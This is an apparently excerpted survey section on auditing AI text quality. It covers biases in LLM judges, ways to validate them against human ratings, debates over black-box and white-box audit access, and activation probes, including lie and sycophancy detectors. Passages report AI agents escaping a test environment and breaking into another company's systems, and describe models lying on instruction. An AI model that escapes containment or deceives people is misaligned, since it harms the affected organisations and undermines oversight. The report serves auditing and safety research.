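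Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 LLM judges supplied only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on three tests of language inference, which include deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The figure could differ for ratings of fluency or coherence, which they did not test.

They also found that a panel can be more accurate when some of the top judges are replaced with models that are less accurate alone but make different mistakes. Replacing at most two judges in panels of five or seven raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

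### Known biases

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* collected estimates of the main biases from earlier research. The studies used different methods, so the ranges are only a rough guide.

| Bias | What the judge favours | Reported size | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The first or the second of two outputs, whatever their quality | 5–15% | Vary the order |
| Length | Longer outputs | 10–20% | Adjust for length |
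| Own output | Text from the judge's own model family | 10–25% | Use a different judge |
| Style | A confident tone, even when the content is wrong | Varies | Score against a rubric |

Order bias is the easiest to correct. Suppose two systems are equally good, but the judge chooses the first output 60% of the time. An auditor who always put system A first would report that A won 60% of the comparisons. LLM-FACETS runs each comparison in both orders, so an auditor can see when the verdict changes with the order and count those cases as ties.

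Length bias varies greatly from one judge to another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs in which one answer was longer because it contained filler. On its scale, a positive number means a preference for the longer answer:

| Judge | Length bias |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

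GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 weren't just rewarding brevity, since they still favoured the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. Length bias is especially damaging to relevance scores because a relevant answer should leave out what the question didn't call for. An auditor using Llama 3.3 70B could score a padded answer higher than a concise one, while an auditor using Claude Sonnet 4 could do the opposite.

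*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge's preference for its own outputs as particularly worrying because it can directly undermine the validity of an evaluation. The evidence for this preference is mixed. *Judging the Judges* found that judges' preferences between model families varied and did not always favor their own family. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that can read both text and images, and found that they tended to score their own outputs higher. Length also swayed these judges more than order did.

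The G-Eval paper warned of a related bias towards machine-written text in general. Such a bias would make a comparison between a chatbot and a human writer unfair even if the judge and the chatbot came from different companies.

### Steady scores and correct scores

Software usually scores more consistently than people, but it can give the same wrong score every time. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured consistency and agreement separately. An early model, GPT-2, wrote 300 replies to 100 questions, and nine people scored each reply from 0 to 100. Two small open models then scored every reply three times with the same rubric.

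| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score | 28 points | 19 points |
| Average overscoring | 23 points | 10 points |

The steadier judge was further from the human scores. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the gap, because their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. The two judges agreed more with each other (0.53) than either did with the human raters, which suggests they shared some errors.

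The judges also agreed with people more on factual questions, where their correlations with the human scores were 0.59 and 0.68, than on writing tasks, where they were 0.16 and 0.13. With 60 replies per task, the last two are too small to distinguish from zero. The study used weak judges and a weak writer, and a single score covered everything from correctness to coherence. It shows that consistent scoring does not guarantee agreement with people, but it does not show how well current judges perform.

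*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) compared the consistency of model judges' verdicts with the consistency of their stated reasons. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements, then answered yes-or-no questions about them, making 115,200 judgements in total. When a model repeated an evaluation, its verdicts matched more than 99% of the time, but high agreement was likely because the temperature was set to 0.

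The reasons varied much more. Shergadwala grouped them by meaning and calculated the share in the largest group. That share was 99% when the question was whether a review included a particular phrase, but only 19% when it was whether the review kept to its word limit. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times. Among the more subjective questions, the share was 70% for whether a career statement told a cohesive story and 35% for whether it was action-oriented.

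If a model judge gives different counts as its reason for a verdict on word count, at least one of them must be wrong. Varying reasons matter less for tone, since a judge could cite different phrases as evidence for the same correct verdict. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything a program can count or match exactly, and model judges for meaning and style.

The study did not compare the verdicts with human ratings, so their near-perfect consistency on subjective questions could come from accurate judges or from judges that pass almost everything. An auditor can find out which by adding some texts that plainly fail.

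### When judges agree with people

Other studies have found much closer agreement. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), people and a model judge scored the same 100 outputs with the same rubric. Their fluency scores had a correlation of 0.86 and averaged 4.39 for the people and 4.34 for the judge.

Macocco and colleagues also checked their judge, the open model OLMo 2 32B, against their own ratings. On a fluency scale of 0 to 2, the judge gave the same score as the human rater for 1,004 of 1,188 outputs and differed by two points for only 15. The kappa was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.82 between the human raters on a small shared set covering several measures.

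Studies differ partly because of the texts they use. Macocco and colleagues' sample ranged from endless repetition to polished prose, so a judge could often tell good from bad. Agreement is harder to achieve and to measure when most texts are about equally good.

### Performance by quality

SummEval allows a comparison of all three qualities on the same texts. Haldar and colleagues tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested six sizes of an older model, Qwen2.5. The table compares the models' agreement with SummEval's experts to how well one expert agreed with the others.

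| Quality | Gemma 3 (alpha) | Qwen 3.5 (alpha) | One expert (alpha) | Qwen2.5 32B (correlation) | One expert (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Fluency | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.79 |

Larger judges generally did better. Averaged over these three qualities and consistency, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.55 for the largest, although the model with 3 billion parameters did worse than the one with 1.5 billion. All these figures are for agreement with experts, and Narayanan's judges hardly agreed with the crowd workers at all.

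#### Fluency

The judges scored fluency far more harshly than the experts, who gave most summaries full marks. Gemma 3 matched the experts' scores for only 13% of the summaries and Qwen 3.5 for 25%. Both still ranked the summaries in roughly the right order, and their internal activations held more information about the experts' ratings than the judges' scores did.

The prompt may partly explain the low scores. SummEval's summaries are all in lower case, and the definition of fluency includes checking for capitalization errors. A judge that took the definition literally would mark down almost every summary, while the experts seem to have overlooked the missing capitals. If so, the scores reflect a badly written definition more than an inability to recognise good sentences.

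Current chatbots rarely write ungrammatical English, which makes overall agreement an even poorer guide. Suppose 20 of 1,000 texts read badly. A judge that flags 18 of them and 49 good texts agrees with the human raters 94.9% of the time. A judge that passes everything agrees 98% of the time but finds none of the bad texts. The auditor should report how many bad texts the judge caught and how many good ones it flagged, and needs enough bad texts in the sample to measure this.

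#### Coherence

Coherence is a better test of a judge, because the experts' scores divided the summaries more evenly between good and bad. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 agreed with the experts almost as closely as one expert agreed with the other two. On this evidence, a judge can identify many of the summaries that read as a heap of unrelated facts.

It is less certain that the judges were responding only to coherence. Gemma 3's coherence and fluency scores agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.53, while the experts' had an alpha of −0.17. Gemma 3 may have given some summaries lower coherence scores because their sentences were clumsy.

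*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found a similar overlap. An LLM judge's coherence scores correlated with human ratings of interpretive accuracy (0.63) and nuance (0.67). The comparison covered only five models and neither correlation was statistically significant, but both are consistent with the judge's coherence scores partly measuring general quality.

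#### Relevance

On relevance, both of Haldar and colleagues' judges had a higher alpha with the experts than a single expert did. This doesn't prove that the judges were better, because the researchers compared each judge with the median of three experts but each expert with the median of only two, which is a less stable standard. The experts also disagreed more about relevance than about coherence or fluency, so even a perfect judge could not have matched all of them.

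Selecting the important points of an article is also different from answering a question. Macocco and colleagues' judge did worst at deciding whether an output followed its instruction, with a kappa of 0.46. In 176 cases it gave 2 out of 2 where the human rater gave 1. Many of these outputs restated the instruction in more detail. For example, one model was told to "Explain a belief" and wrote a definition of the word "belief". The judge accepted this as relevant, but the human raters wanted an explanation of a particular belief.

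### Other languages and longer texts

Judges are less dependable in languages with little training text. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a study by Fu and Liu of five judges in 25 languages. Average agreement was only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and it was lower for languages with few resources. Judges trained for multilingual use had the same problem.

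*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews similar research, including a study of Indian languages in which agreement between people and an LLM judge averaged a kappa of 0.49 when they compared two outputs and 0.31 when they scored one at a time. Agreement was very low for Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. Even so, the people's and the judge's rankings of the systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.76, which means they put about 88% of the pairs of systems in the same order. Errors on single texts can partly cancel out in a ranking, so a judge may be good enough to compare systems but not to decide whether one Bengali answer reads well.

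Some studies in the review used a judge in several languages without checking its scores against human ratings. A good result in English cannot replace this check, because the judge may handle the other language less well and the definition of good style may differ.

Most of the direct evidence also comes from short texts. SummEval's summaries are a few sentences long, Tiwari's replies averaged 130 characters, and Macocco and colleagues limited most outputs to 100 tokens. In a 20-page report, the conclusion may contradict the introduction even though each page is coherent. An auditor can't assume that a judge that detects a badly ordered paragraph will also detect such a contradiction.

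### Validating the judge for each task

Defenders of model judges accept that performance varies, so they say auditors should test a judge on the kind of text it will score. People rate a sample, the judge rates the same texts, and the auditor uses the judge on the rest only if the two sets of ratings agree well enough.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, turned this into a six-stage procedure and tried most of it on AI coaches for dental hygiene students:

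1. Decide what to measure. Keep a quality only if a rubric can define it, and leave checks with a known answer to ordinary code.
2. Look for unusable scores, such as missing numbers or the same score for every text.
3. Compare each candidate judge with established commercial models.
4. Test whether a judge favours its own model family or the family that supplied the training data.
5. Check whether the choice between systems depends on which judge scored them.
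6. Have experts grade the outputs without seeing the judges' scores. Keep a judge if it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another.

The early stages showed that some of one coach's answers had been cut short, and that one commercial judge had reported invented facts that no other judge could confirm. Two open judges gave scores similar to those of the commercial judges on six of seven measures. But DeShong and colleagues have not yet carried out the sixth stage, and they warn that judges can agree with one another and still be inaccurate.

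A larger human-rated sample shows more precisely how well a judge's scores agree with people's. If the scores correlate at 0.55 on 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation is about 0.40 to 0.67. With 300 texts, it narrows to about 0.47 to 0.62. Three people rating 300 texts for fluency, coherence and relevance would produce 2,700 scores, about a twentieth of the number in SummEval. The judge could then score many thousands of similar texts.

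A software judge reduces the need for human ratings only while the texts remain similar to those it was tested on. A judge that passed because it detected endless repetition may miss the subtler faults of a newer model, so the auditor needs a new human-rated sample when the system, the task or the language changes.

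## The view that auditors must look inside the model

A software judge scores a text from its words alone. Some researchers argue that auditors should also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt, because these can hold information that does not appear in the text. Auditors can examine the activations of the system under audit, which requires the developer's permission unless the model is open. They can also examine those of the judge, which they can often download.

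### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to evaluating software without reading or changing its source code. They make three main objections:

- A system can receive too many different inputs for anyone to test them all. Auditors have to guess which prompts matter, and they can miss failures that only an unusual prompt triggers.
- Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot's answer is harmless, they cannot tell whether the model wrote it that way or a filter replaced something worse.
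- The results depend on how the auditor writes the prompts. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions and leave the underlying fault in place.

Black-box tests can prove that a fault exists by finding an example, but they can't prove that it doesn't. Casper and colleagues consider a model that may tailor its answers to users' political views. However many balanced answers an auditor collects, the next prompt could still produce a slanted one. The auditor would have stronger evidence against tailoring if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, because the model would then have nothing to base the slant on. In practice, an auditor can show only that the classifiers they tried did not find the information.

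Cen and Alur defend black-box access mainly by comparing it with access to a model's training data, training procedure or untrained design. Querying the finished system gives direct evidence of how it behaves. None of the alternatives determines that behavior, because the same data or design can produce many different models. Around 2017, for example, one of Facebook's ranking formulas gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Reading the formula would have given an auditor reason for concern but would not have measured what users saw.

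Black-box tests also work for any architecture, so an auditor can run the same test on every developer's model and doesn't have to rewrite it when a model changes. The tests reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can run them before release.

The two positions overlap. Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum, and accept that it can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They would base any further access on the evidence a particular test requires, and think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny.

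Developers object that deeper access could leak their technology. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or having auditors work in secure rooms at the developer's offices. They also point to the confidentiality contracts that financial auditors sign.

### Measuring what access is worth

Cen later helped to test the question by experiment. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own classifier. They did this for three tasks:

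| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the error by only 0.01–0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04–0.10 if the auditor's classifier was large enough |
| Detect a developer who reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Essential, because with predictions alone the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance |
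| Detect lies | Four open language models | Large for the first hidden layer, and small after that |

The second task is relevant to Cen and Alur's earlier claim that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice, because that guarantee holds only if the auditor receives the system's real responses.

In the third task, a reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. Auditors with 3,000 labelled transcripts and no internal access reached an AUROC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 from 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000.

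Estimating how often a chatbot's answers are irrelevant or badly written is most like the first task, because it also means averaging over outputs. An auditor doing this would probably learn more from a larger sample of answers than from access to the chatbot's weights.

### The access that outside auditors have had

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of the most advanced models have mostly had black-box access. Some could also read the model's written reasoning. Evaluators usually had days rather than weeks, and two groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access and treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, but it doesn't specify what appropriate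 access includes.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to fill this gap. The first combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, the second grey-box access with substantial information, and the third white-box access with comprehensive information. *Frontier AI Auditing* described grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited" in January 2026.

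Outside evaluators did not get full access after a serious incident later that year either. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the evaluation group METR sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they had less than black-box access to it.

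In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter responding to AI companies' calls to place outside evaluators within their operations. They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addressed how to ensure that such access produced useful results. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

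These arrangements concern safety rather than the quality of ordinary answers, but an outsider who wanted to inspect a proprietary chatbot's activations would face the same obstacles. Researchers therefore develop their methods on open models. All the results below come from such models and may not hold for the leading proprietary ones.

### How an internal probe works

The main tool for reading activations is the internal probe, a simple classifier trained to test what information they hold. For each token, each layer of a language model produces a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In the version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, there are 62 layers and each vector has 5,376 numbers. An auditor could build a probe for false answers as follows:

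1. Collect activations. The auditor runs the model on many questions and answers, and saves the vector from one layer at one token, often the last.
2. Label the outputs. A person or an answer key marks each answer as true or false.
3. Fit a simple classifier. A program finds the weights that best predict the labels from the vectors.
4. Test it on held-out data. The probe predicts labels for answers that played no part in the fitting.

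A common linear probe has this form:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the vector of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is a constant. The expression *w* · *h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. If a vector had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.3, the sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and the probe would give the answer a 69% probability of being true. A simpler method uses the average vector for true answers minus the average for false ones as the weights.

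The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one could learn the task itself. Activations carry traces of the words in the text, and with enough labelled examples, a large neural network could learn to identify ungrammatical sentences from those traces. It would score well even if the model had computed nothing about grammar, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model held this information. A linear probe can only weight and add the activations, though it may miss information stored in a more complicated form.

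### Probes for false statements

Early probes for truth seemed to work well. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers to recognise true statements, but that Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann later showed such probes failed on negated ones. A probe trained on sentences such as "Paris is in France" might learn which words usually appear together, and so also classify "Paris is not in France" as true.

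Newer studies test probes on material that differs from their training data. The table gives the AUROC:

| Study | Training material | Same kind of material | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Statements of one type, such as empirical or logical | Above 0.95 | About 0.55 on two kinds of lying |
| Goyal and colleagues | Lies told on instruction | 0.99 | 0.67 on average for three other kinds of lie |
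| Bhandari and colleagues | A model's own answers to trivia questions | 0.69–0.76 | 0.57–0.74 on two other sets of questions |

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But the probes almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model changed its answer to a science question after a user who claimed expertise preferred a different one.

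A probe trained on all the kinds of material together did well on each of them, so the information was present in the activations. To find it, though, an auditor would need labelled examples of each kind of falsehood. More examples of one kind may not help the probe detect others. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, adding them slightly lowered the average score on other kinds of lie.

Detecting lies is also different from detecting mistakes. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to an accuracy audit. It tested whether probes could detect three small models' wrong answers from the models' own activations. Ordinary probes can do well at this task without detecting correctness if, for example, wrong answers tend to be longer. Bhandari and colleagues prevented this by adding the word "True" or "False" to each answer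 and training the probe to predict whether the added word was right. Correct and incorrect answers each appeared equally often with both words, so length alone could not reveal the label.

The change helped most on unfamiliar questions. For Google's Gemma 2, an ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 on trivia to 0.54 on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects. The new probe's AUROC fell only from 0.76 to 0.65. The two probes also read the activations at different tokens, so the change may not explain the whole difference.

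These probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers. They beat the best linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10 on trivia, and did better in five of six tests on other questions. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the signal. The networks may also have learned some of the task themselves, but memorising trivia would not explain their success on new questions.

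Wording also affects how well probes work. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typing errors to simple statements, changed their word order or translated them into French and Spanish. On the original statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Performance fell as the altered text became less like typical training text, even when the researchers trained new probes on it. This suggests the weakness is in the model's activations and not just in the probe. Results were even more sensitive to the changes when the researchers prompted the model to say whether each statement was true and read its token probabilities. A probe may therefore be less dependable on badly written or translated text, where an auditor might need it most.

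A probe also cannot recover knowledge that the model lacks. If a model has learned a misconception, its activations may look the same for the false claim as for a true one, so a probe can miss the error, as repeated questioning can.

### Looking inside the judge

Haldar and colleagues applied probes to model judges instead of the systems that wrote the text. They asked whether Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 held better information about the SummEval summaries than their scores suggested. The study had four steps:

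1. While each judge scored the summaries for the four qualities, the researchers saved its activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it produced the score. Their main results use layer 53, which is near the output in both models.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network, converted each vector into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero. A feature "fires" when it is not zero. Only 132 to 152 of Gemma 3's 16,384 features, and 182 to 213 of Qwen 3.5's 81,920, ever fired for a given quality.
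3. Using 1,280 of the summaries, the researchers selected features that fired disproportionately often on those the experts had rated highly (4 or 5) or poorly (1 to 3). This left between 42 and 87 features for each quality and judge.
4. They trained a simple probe on those features to predict the median expert rating from 1 to 5, and tested it on the other 320 summaries.

To select a feature, they required a statistically significant link with the ratings and an effect size above 0.2 in either direction:

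*h* = 2(arcsin √*p* − arcsin √*π*)

Here *h* is the effect size, *p* is the share of the feature's firings that fall on highly rated summaries, and *π* is the share of all summaries that are highly rated. For fluency, *π* was about 0.91. If a feature fired on 100 summaries and 75 were highly rated, *h* would be about −0.42, and the feature would count as a sign of poor fluency even though most of those summaries were highly rated.

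The table compares the judges' scores and the probes' predictions with the expert ratings. The figures are Krippendorff's alphas for the 320 test summaries, so they differ slightly from those for the full set.

| Quality | Gemma 3's score | Gemma 3 probe | Qwen 3.5's score | Qwen 3.5 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
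| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes agreed with the experts more than the judges' scores did in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was consistency for Gemma 3, where the judge's score agreed with the experts more. On fluency, the judges' scores agreed with the experts less than chance would predict, while the probes agreed with the experts about as well as one expert did with the others. The probes' gains on relevance were small enough to be due to chance.

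The activations also separated the four qualities to some extent. Haldar and colleagues selected features from each of two halves of the training summaries. For Gemma 3, 86% of the features matched when both halves used the same quality and 62% when they used different ones. For Qwen 3.5, the figures were 83% and 40%. Some of this difference would arise anyway, because the experts' ratings differed between the four qualities.

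#### Where the improvement came from

The probes had an advantage over the judges because they learned from 1,280 expert ratings. To measure this advantage, Haldar and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the probabilities each judge gave to the five possible scores, instead of on activations. On fluency, this classifier's alpha was 0.38 for Gemma 3 and 0.39 for Qwen 3.5. Learning how the experts used the scale therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement for Gemma 3 and seven-tenths for Qwen 3.5. The activations added about 0.2 to alpha for both models.

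An auditor could therefore use token probabilities and some expert ratings to correct much of the judges' harshness on fluency. If the rubric led the judges to penalise the summaries' missing capitals, a probe trained on the experts' ratings could also learn to ignore them.

Another concern is that the same 100 articles and 16 summarization systems appeared in both the training and test sets. A probe might recognise a weak system's style and predict a low rating without detecting any fault. Haldar and colleagues tested this with a classifier that used 13 surface features, such as sentence length, punctuation and repetition. Its alpha reached only 0.14 on coherence and was zero or negative on the other qualities. This makes it less likely that the probes relied on style, but a test on new articles and systems would be more convincing.

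It is also unclear what the selected features represent. Haldar and colleagues looked up automatically generated descriptions of Gemma 3's 140 selected features. The largest identifiable groups concerned numbers and computer code, and very few were clearly connected with judging a summary. The study also didn't test whether the judges use these features to choose a score. An auditor could use such a probe to predict an expert's rating, but not to explain to a developer why a summary deserved it.

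### What inside access adds for each quality

The text already contains what an auditor has to assess for fluency, coherence and relevance, and Haldar and colleagues' method needs access only to the judge's activations. The evidence so far suggests that adding a probe to an open judge could improve scores for fluency and coherence, but the benefit for relevance is uncertain. The benefit for consistency with a source depends on the judge.

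Access to the audited model itself is more useful for assessing accuracy, because its activations may show that an answer is wrong when the text gives no sign of it. A probe could help an auditor decide which answers to check first, but it could not replace the checking. An AUROC of 0.67 means that the probe ranks a random false reply as less suspicious than a random true one about a third of the time. The auditor would also need to test the probe on the kind of question that users ask.

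Every probe learns the standard set by its labels. Bhandari and colleagues labelled answers by comparing their wording with an answer key, so they marked a model wrong when it asked the user to clarify an ambiguous question. A probe trained on those labels could learn to flag sensible requests for clarification as errors. A probe trained on the SummEval crowd workers' ratings would learn a different idea of fluency from one trained on the experts' ratings, and the activations could not show which was right.

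## Whose judgement sets the standard for fluency, coherence and relevance

Researchers decide whether to trust an automatic score of fluency, coherence or relevance by comparing it with people's ratings. If two groups of raters disagree, the score cannot match both, so whether researchers trust it can depend on which group they choose.

The case for a human standard is that people write text for readers. A sentence that all its readers find natural can hardly lack fluency, whereas a claim can be false even if every reader believes it. Fluency is therefore little more than how readers react to a text, and the same is largely true of coherence. This argument favours asking the people who will use the text, but auditors seldom do so and usually ask experts or hire crowd workers online.

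The case for experts is that they notice faults other people miss. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies that support using crowd workers as raters tested older translation systems. Almost anyone can spot a garbled sentence, but better systems make subtler mistakes. The paper also hypothesised that raters who see only isolated sentences would miss errors that depend on the surrounding text, which would include most failures of coherence.

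Crowd workers cost less than specialists and may resemble ordinary readers more closely. An expert on summarization might mark down a fault that no newspaper reader would notice. But crowd workers still differ from ordinary readers, because they read for payment and have no use for the text.

### One judge and two panels

Narayanan tested how much the choice of panel matters by comparing the six Qwen2.5 judges' scores with the average ratings of SummEval's three experts and, separately, of its five crowd workers. The table gives the correlations for the largest judge:

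| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowd worker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

An auditor would consider this judge fairly good after checking it against the experts, but would reject it after checking it against the crowd workers. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did, so the difference isn't explained by a weak judge. Using a larger model as the judge didn't help either, since no model's average correlation with the crowd exceeded about 0.05.

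Careless rating doesn't explain it either, because the crowd workers agreed with one another. Narayanan estimated the reliability of each panel's average with a standard formula:

*R*ₖ = *kR*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁)

Here *R*₁ is the reliability of one rater and *k* is the number of raters. For coherence, *R*₁ was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.56 for the experts, which gives a reliability of 0.83 for the five crowd workers together and 0.79 for the three experts. Researchers often correct for noise in human ratings by dividing a correlation by the square root of the panel's reliability. This correction raises the judge's correlation with the crowd on coherence only from 0.030 to 0.033.

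Both panels would therefore pass a reliability check. But their ratings are almost unrelated, so they cannot both be valid measures of the same quality. The reliability figures don't show this problem, and averaging all eight raters' scores in a dataset would hide it.

### What the two panels responded to

Narayanan also measured how much of the variation in the ratings depended on which system wrote the summary, and how much on which article it summarized. If one system's summaries all scored 5 and another's all scored 3, the system would explain 100% of the variation. The ranges cover the four qualities:

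| Ratings | Explained by the system | Explained by the article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18–34% | 5–23% |
| Crowd workers | About 1% | 11–16% |
| Largest judge | 32–45% | 13–18% |
| Expected by chance | About 1% | About 6% |

The experts' ratings separated good systems from bad ones, but the crowd workers' ratings did not, so the latter are of no use for ranking the 16 systems, which is the benchmark's main purpose. Narayanan suggests that auditors check whether a panel's ratings separate good systems from bad ones before relying on them. A panel that passes this check may still be measuring the wrong thing.

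The crowd's ratings varied partly with the article, perhaps because an interesting story made all 16 of its summaries seem better. But the article explains at most 16% of the variation in the crowd's average ratings, and about 83% of that variation was consistent between workers (a reliability of 0.83). So most of the workers' agreement must have been about particular summaries, and neither the experts' ratings nor the judge's showed the same differences.

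Haldar and colleagues noted that the crowd workers scored the four qualities almost interchangeably, while the experts distinguished between them. The workers may have rated a general impression, but that wouldn't fully explain why they disagreed with the experts overall. Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two panels' overall averages. Summary length doesn't explain the crowd's ratings either.

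The cause is still unknown. The panels differed in procedure as well as membership, because only the experts had a second round with visible scores. A mistake in the data could also produce this pattern. If the published file had matched the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right article, the workers would still appear to agree with one another, and their ratings would still depend on the article but not on the system that wrote the summary. Narayanan confirmed that agreement within each panel matched earlier published figures, but such a mix-up would not change that agreement. There is no direct evidence of a mistake, and asking new crowd workers to rate some of the same summaries would test for one.

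The study covers one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt template. Narayanan warns against concluding that the crowd workers did poor work, since SummEval had screened them and paid them an average of $12 an hour. The result shows that the panels are not interchangeable, but it does not show which is right.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

Machine translation researchers met a similar problem earlier. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-rate entries from a 2020 translation contest. They chose ten sets of English–German translations and ten of Chinese–English, including some by people. The professionals marked each error and its severity, and the researchers converted the marks into penalty points:

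- A major error cost 5 points.
- A minor error cost 1 point, or 0.1 if it concerned only punctuation.
- A passage too garbled to analyse cost 25 points.

The contest's own raters were crowd workers for Chinese to English and a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. The English-to-German raters ranked one human translation, a deliberately free paraphrase, last of ten, while the professionals ranked it third. The crowd workers ranked a human translation from Chinese last of nine, while the professionals ranked it second of ten. For Chinese to English, the two groups' rankings were negatively correlated.

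The contest used a different rating method, which might account for some of these changes. But Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals rate the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. For English–German, the crowd's averages for the ten sets all fell between 4.85 and 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs. The crowd workers ranked the German paraphrase below two machine systems, and they ranked one of the human translations from Chinese seventh.

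This is better evidence for expertise than SummEval provides, because the scale stayed the same. It is still imperfect, since each passage received three professional ratings and only one from the crowd. Freitag and colleagues believe that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate. Translators also have an advantage partly because they know both languages, which matters less when people judge the fluency of a text in their own language.

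Almost all the automatic metrics in the study agreed with the professionals' ranking more closely than the contest's human ratings did. In Narayanan's study, too, software could match experts' judgements more closely than another group of people did.

Experts also disagree with one another. For fluency in the Chinese–English translations, the strictest professional gave a penalty score nearly twice the average, while the most lenient gave one little more than half the average.

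Someone also has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Suppose one translation has a single major mistranslation and another has four minor faults of style, each counting for 1 point. If a major error counts for 5 points, the second translation is better. If it counts for 3, the first is better. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. They accept that the right weights depend on the use. A translator can find the errors in both a safety manual and an advertisement, but how much an awkward sentence matters in each depends on what the readers need.

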